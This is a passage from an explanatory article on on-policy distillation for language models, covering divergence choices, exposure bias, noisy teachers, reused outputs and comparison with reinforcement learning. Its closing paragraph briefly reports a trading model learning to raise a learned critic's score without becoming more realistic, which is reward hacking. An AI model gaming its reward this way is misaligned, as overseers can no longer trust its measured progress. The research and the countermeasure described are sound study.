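where v runs over all tokens. Both are zero when the models agree, so the choice matters only when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher starts the German for "thank you" with "Danke" or "Vielen", each with a probability of 0.495, and gives 0.01 to a wrong word. Suppose also that a small student can learn only one of two distributions:

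| Student's probabilities (Danke, Vielen, wrong word) | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward divergence favours the student that covers both good words, even though a third of its outputs start with the wrong word, while reverse divergence favours the one that concentrates on "Danke". Agarwal and colleagues found that which divergence worked better depended on the task, and that reverse divergence made outputs less varied.

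Many implementations of the reverse version look only at the token the student actually wrote. They raise or lower its probability in proportion to

A_t = log p(y_t) − log q(y_t)

If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, A_t is −1.6 and training makes the token less likely. Scoring tokens this way saves a lot of computation, but Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that a negative score doesn't identify a better token. If the student almost never generates the token the teacher prefers, it gets little direct help in finding that token.

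### First results and adoption

Agarwal and colleagues used a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77 to 800 million. On-policy distillation improved the students 2.1 times as much in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic as common forms of distillation on fixed outputs. In summarisation, it did better with 5% of the articles and no human summaries than ordinary distillation did with the full dataset. All the students had already undergone ordinary fine-tuning, because a teacher can give little useful feedback on the outputs of an untrained student.

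Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among recent models whose developers report using on-policy distillation or something close to it. On-policy distillation can also restore skills that a model has lost. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes training Qwen3-8B on internal company documents and chat data, which lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher brought the score back to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned about the company.

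### How far outputs drift

If exposure bias is the problem, a student should diverge more from its teacher on its own prefixes than on correct ones. Chen, Zhao and colleagues measured this in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026), using models that answer questions about images. They added up the divergence along each answer for 1,000 examples with answers longer than 100 tokens. As length increased, the total grew faster on the student's own prefixes than on correct ones.

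After ordinary distillation, the excess error, as Arora and colleagues defined it, was about 30%. Chen and colleagues then changed the training slightly, so that the student proposed four next tokens at each position in the reference answer and learned to match the teacher's predictions for the token after each. The excess fell to between 0% and 10%, although training never took the student more than one token away from the reference. The average score on six benchmarks rose only from 65.0 to 66.4.

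In *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading*, Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues (2026) studied much longer outputs. Their model simulates a stock exchange by generating a stream of messages (orders, cancellations and trades) for Google shares, each 26 tokens long. Over 500 messages, the simulated data's divergence from real market data grew to 3.1 times its initial level.

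They then trained the model on whole generated sequences, using the score of a critic, a network that learns to distinguish real sequences from generated ones. Divergence grew to only 2.3 times its initial level. The amount accumulated above that level fell by 26% (95% interval 20% to 33%), and total divergence, which includes the initial level, fell by 11%. The same amount of computation spent on more next-token training had no clear effect, so too little training doesn't explain the drift. The experiment had no teacher, so it supports training on a model's own outputs in general rather than distillation in particular. As with MIXER, the changed objective may explain some of the gain.

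### Learning from a teacher that makes mistakes

The guarantee of Foster and colleagues compares the student with the teacher that wrote the data, including the teacher's mistakes. Under the guarantee's conditions, even DAgger can't do better in general, so on-policy training seems to have little to add by this measure. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study what it takes to match the teacher as it would be without its mistakes.

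In this model, the teacher follows a clean expert at each step with probability 1 − η, and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution. An output of H tokens is therefore free of noise with probability (1 − η)^H. With η = 1% and H = 1,000, about one output in 23,000 is free of noise. In the worst case, a student can learn nothing from the steps after a noisy one, and the number of outputs it needs for imitation grows exponentially with H.

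On-policy training avoids this because the student writes the prefix. Once the student has learned the early steps, it can reach the 900th token without an error, and the teacher's output there is still clean 99% of the time. Sriraman and colleagues prove that a variant of on-policy distillation needs a number of rounds that grows only with H² when the noise is known. If the clean expert always has a single correct action and the noise is limited, the number of rounds doesn't grow with length, even when the noise is unknown. Like the earlier guarantee, both results require the student's model class to contain the clean expert.

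Their experiments covered adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and solving school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Their variant clearly beat both imitation of fixed outputs and standard on-policy distillation when the teacher was noisy, and did about as well as both when the teacher was clean. But the noise was severe. In the GSM8K test, they sampled the teacher at a temperature of 4, which makes improbable tokens far more common than in normal use. The results support the proposed mechanism but don't show how much an ordinary teacher's mistakes matter.

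### Whether the outputs must be fresh

On-policy distillation is slow because the student model must keep generating new outputs during training. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested sampling the outputs once, from the student before training, and reusing them throughout. On mathematics problems, this method scored higher than on-policy distillation for 14 of 17 student-teacher pairs and at most 2.6 points lower for the other three. It also trained up to 11.4 times faster.

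The table shows three of the pairs. Overlap is the share of their 64 most probable next tokens that the student and teacher have in common before training. The other columns give average accuracy on competition problems, in percent.

| Student | Overlap | Before training | Fresh outputs | Outputs sampled once | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 62.5% | 9.0 | 26.2 | 39.8 | 47.5 |
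| Qwen3, 4 billion | 62.5% | 18.3 | 44.9 | 57.4 | 62.1 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2, 30 billion | 89.3% | 67.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.4 |

Zhao and colleagues took the 26.2 from another paper, so part of that gap could come from differences in set-up, but the gap in the second row is nearly as large. Across all 17 pairs, the shortcut's advantage was larger when the overlap was lower, with a correlation of −0.73.

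The proposed explanation is that when the student and teacher differ a lot, the student's outputs grow longer during training and fill up with repeated self-corrections, which the teacher would never generate and scores unreliably. The untrained student's outputs are shorter and stay closer to the teacher's distribution. Training on the teacher's outputs worked less well than training on the untrained student's, so student-generated prefixes still help, but they don't have to come from the current student.

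### A teacher on unfamiliar prefixes

DAgger assumes an expert who knows what to do in any state. A teacher model has the same weakness as its student, because a bad prefix is unfamiliar to it too. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model was asked how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The correct answer is none, because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly on its own, gave low probability to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from the preceding text.

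The company calls this training signal "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. But a teacher can also assign high probability to bad behaviour after a bad prefix. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that teachers can reward repetitive or meaningless text when the student's prefix already contains it.

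*O2PD* (Zu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a teacher model continues a student's partial solutions to MATH500 problems, and how well the student continues the teacher's. Working alone, the 1.7-billion-parameter student solved 73.8% of the problems and the 4-billion-parameter teacher solved 85.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell as the student's partial solution got longer, while the student's accuracy rose as it was given more of the teacher's solution.

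Some of this was inevitable, because when the prefix is the student's entire solution, the teacher has nothing left to write and the score of 73.8% is the student's own. The test shows that the teacher doesn't always reach the right answer after the student has made a mistake, but it doesn't directly measure whether the teacher's next-token predictions are wrong.

Zu and colleagues conclude that training should use only the first 20% of each output. Together with changes to the loss, this improved average scores by up to 5.29 points over ordinary on-policy distillation. Zhao and colleagues found instead that, with the same number of training tokens, complete outputs worked better than the first quarter, half or three quarters. The results may differ because Zu and colleagues truncated outputs generated during training, whose later parts can drift far from the teacher, while Zhao and colleagues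 truncated outputs the student had generated before training.

### Two teachers and a long output

Distillation can also go wrong when no teacher gives misleading advice. In an example by Di and colleagues, outputs consist of H letters, each a or b, and the correct first letter is a. One teacher, an expert with a weight of 0.9, picks a first with probability 0.99. If the first letter is a, the expert writes a with probability 0.99 at every later position. If the first letter is b, it picks a or b with equal probability at each later position. A second teacher, with a weight of 0.1, always picks at random. This teacher can represent the initial student if training also aims to keep the student close to its starting point.

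Minimising reverse divergence over whole outputs gives each output a probability proportional to

expert(y)^0.9 × random(y)^0.1

The random teacher gives every output the same probability, so its factor cancels. That leaves the power of 0.9, which makes improbable outputs relatively more probable. After an a, nearly all the probability belongs to a few outputs, while after a b it is spread over 2^(H−1) equally improbable ones, which all gain. Each extra letter multiplies the total weight of the outputs after b by 1.072, but that of the outputs after a by only 1.007.

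| Letters in the output | Chance that the first letter is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 40 | 85% |
| 68 | 49% |
| 100 | 11% |

Forward divergence simply averages the two teachers' probabilities, so the chance is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 94%, at any length.

The example applies to an objective that accounts for how each token affects everything after it. Thinking Machines Lab's version scores each token separately and ignores later ones. With the same two teachers, its target for the first letter would be right 98% of the time at every length, so this effect can't explain all of on-policy distillation's problems with long outputs.

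### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on whole outputs, as in MIXER and GrammarRL, also trains a model on its own prefixes, but the feedback is much sparser than from a teacher that scores every token. A reward for a correct final answer carries at most one bit of information, however long the output is, and it doesn't show where a mistake occurred.

To measure the difference, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then used the trained model as the teacher for the original one. Distillation reached the same performance in fewer than 10 updates. The company also quotes results from Qwen3's developers on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% from the same starting score in 1,800. Neither comparison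 includes the compute used to produce the teacher.

A reward for a correct answer stays accurate however strange the prefix is, and it can train a student to outperform its teacher. Developers can also combine a reward with distillation. Agarwal and colleagues did this for summarisation, and their student's summaries were more factually consistent than the teacher's. LMSYS (2026) describes a version of the training software Miles that offers distillation alone or combined with a reward.

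A learned reward is easier to exploit. In the trading experiment, realism improved for the first 15 to 20 updates and then declined, as the model learned to raise the critic's score without producing more realistic markets. Bismuth and colleagues therefore chose which version to keep using measures of realism that did not involve the critic.
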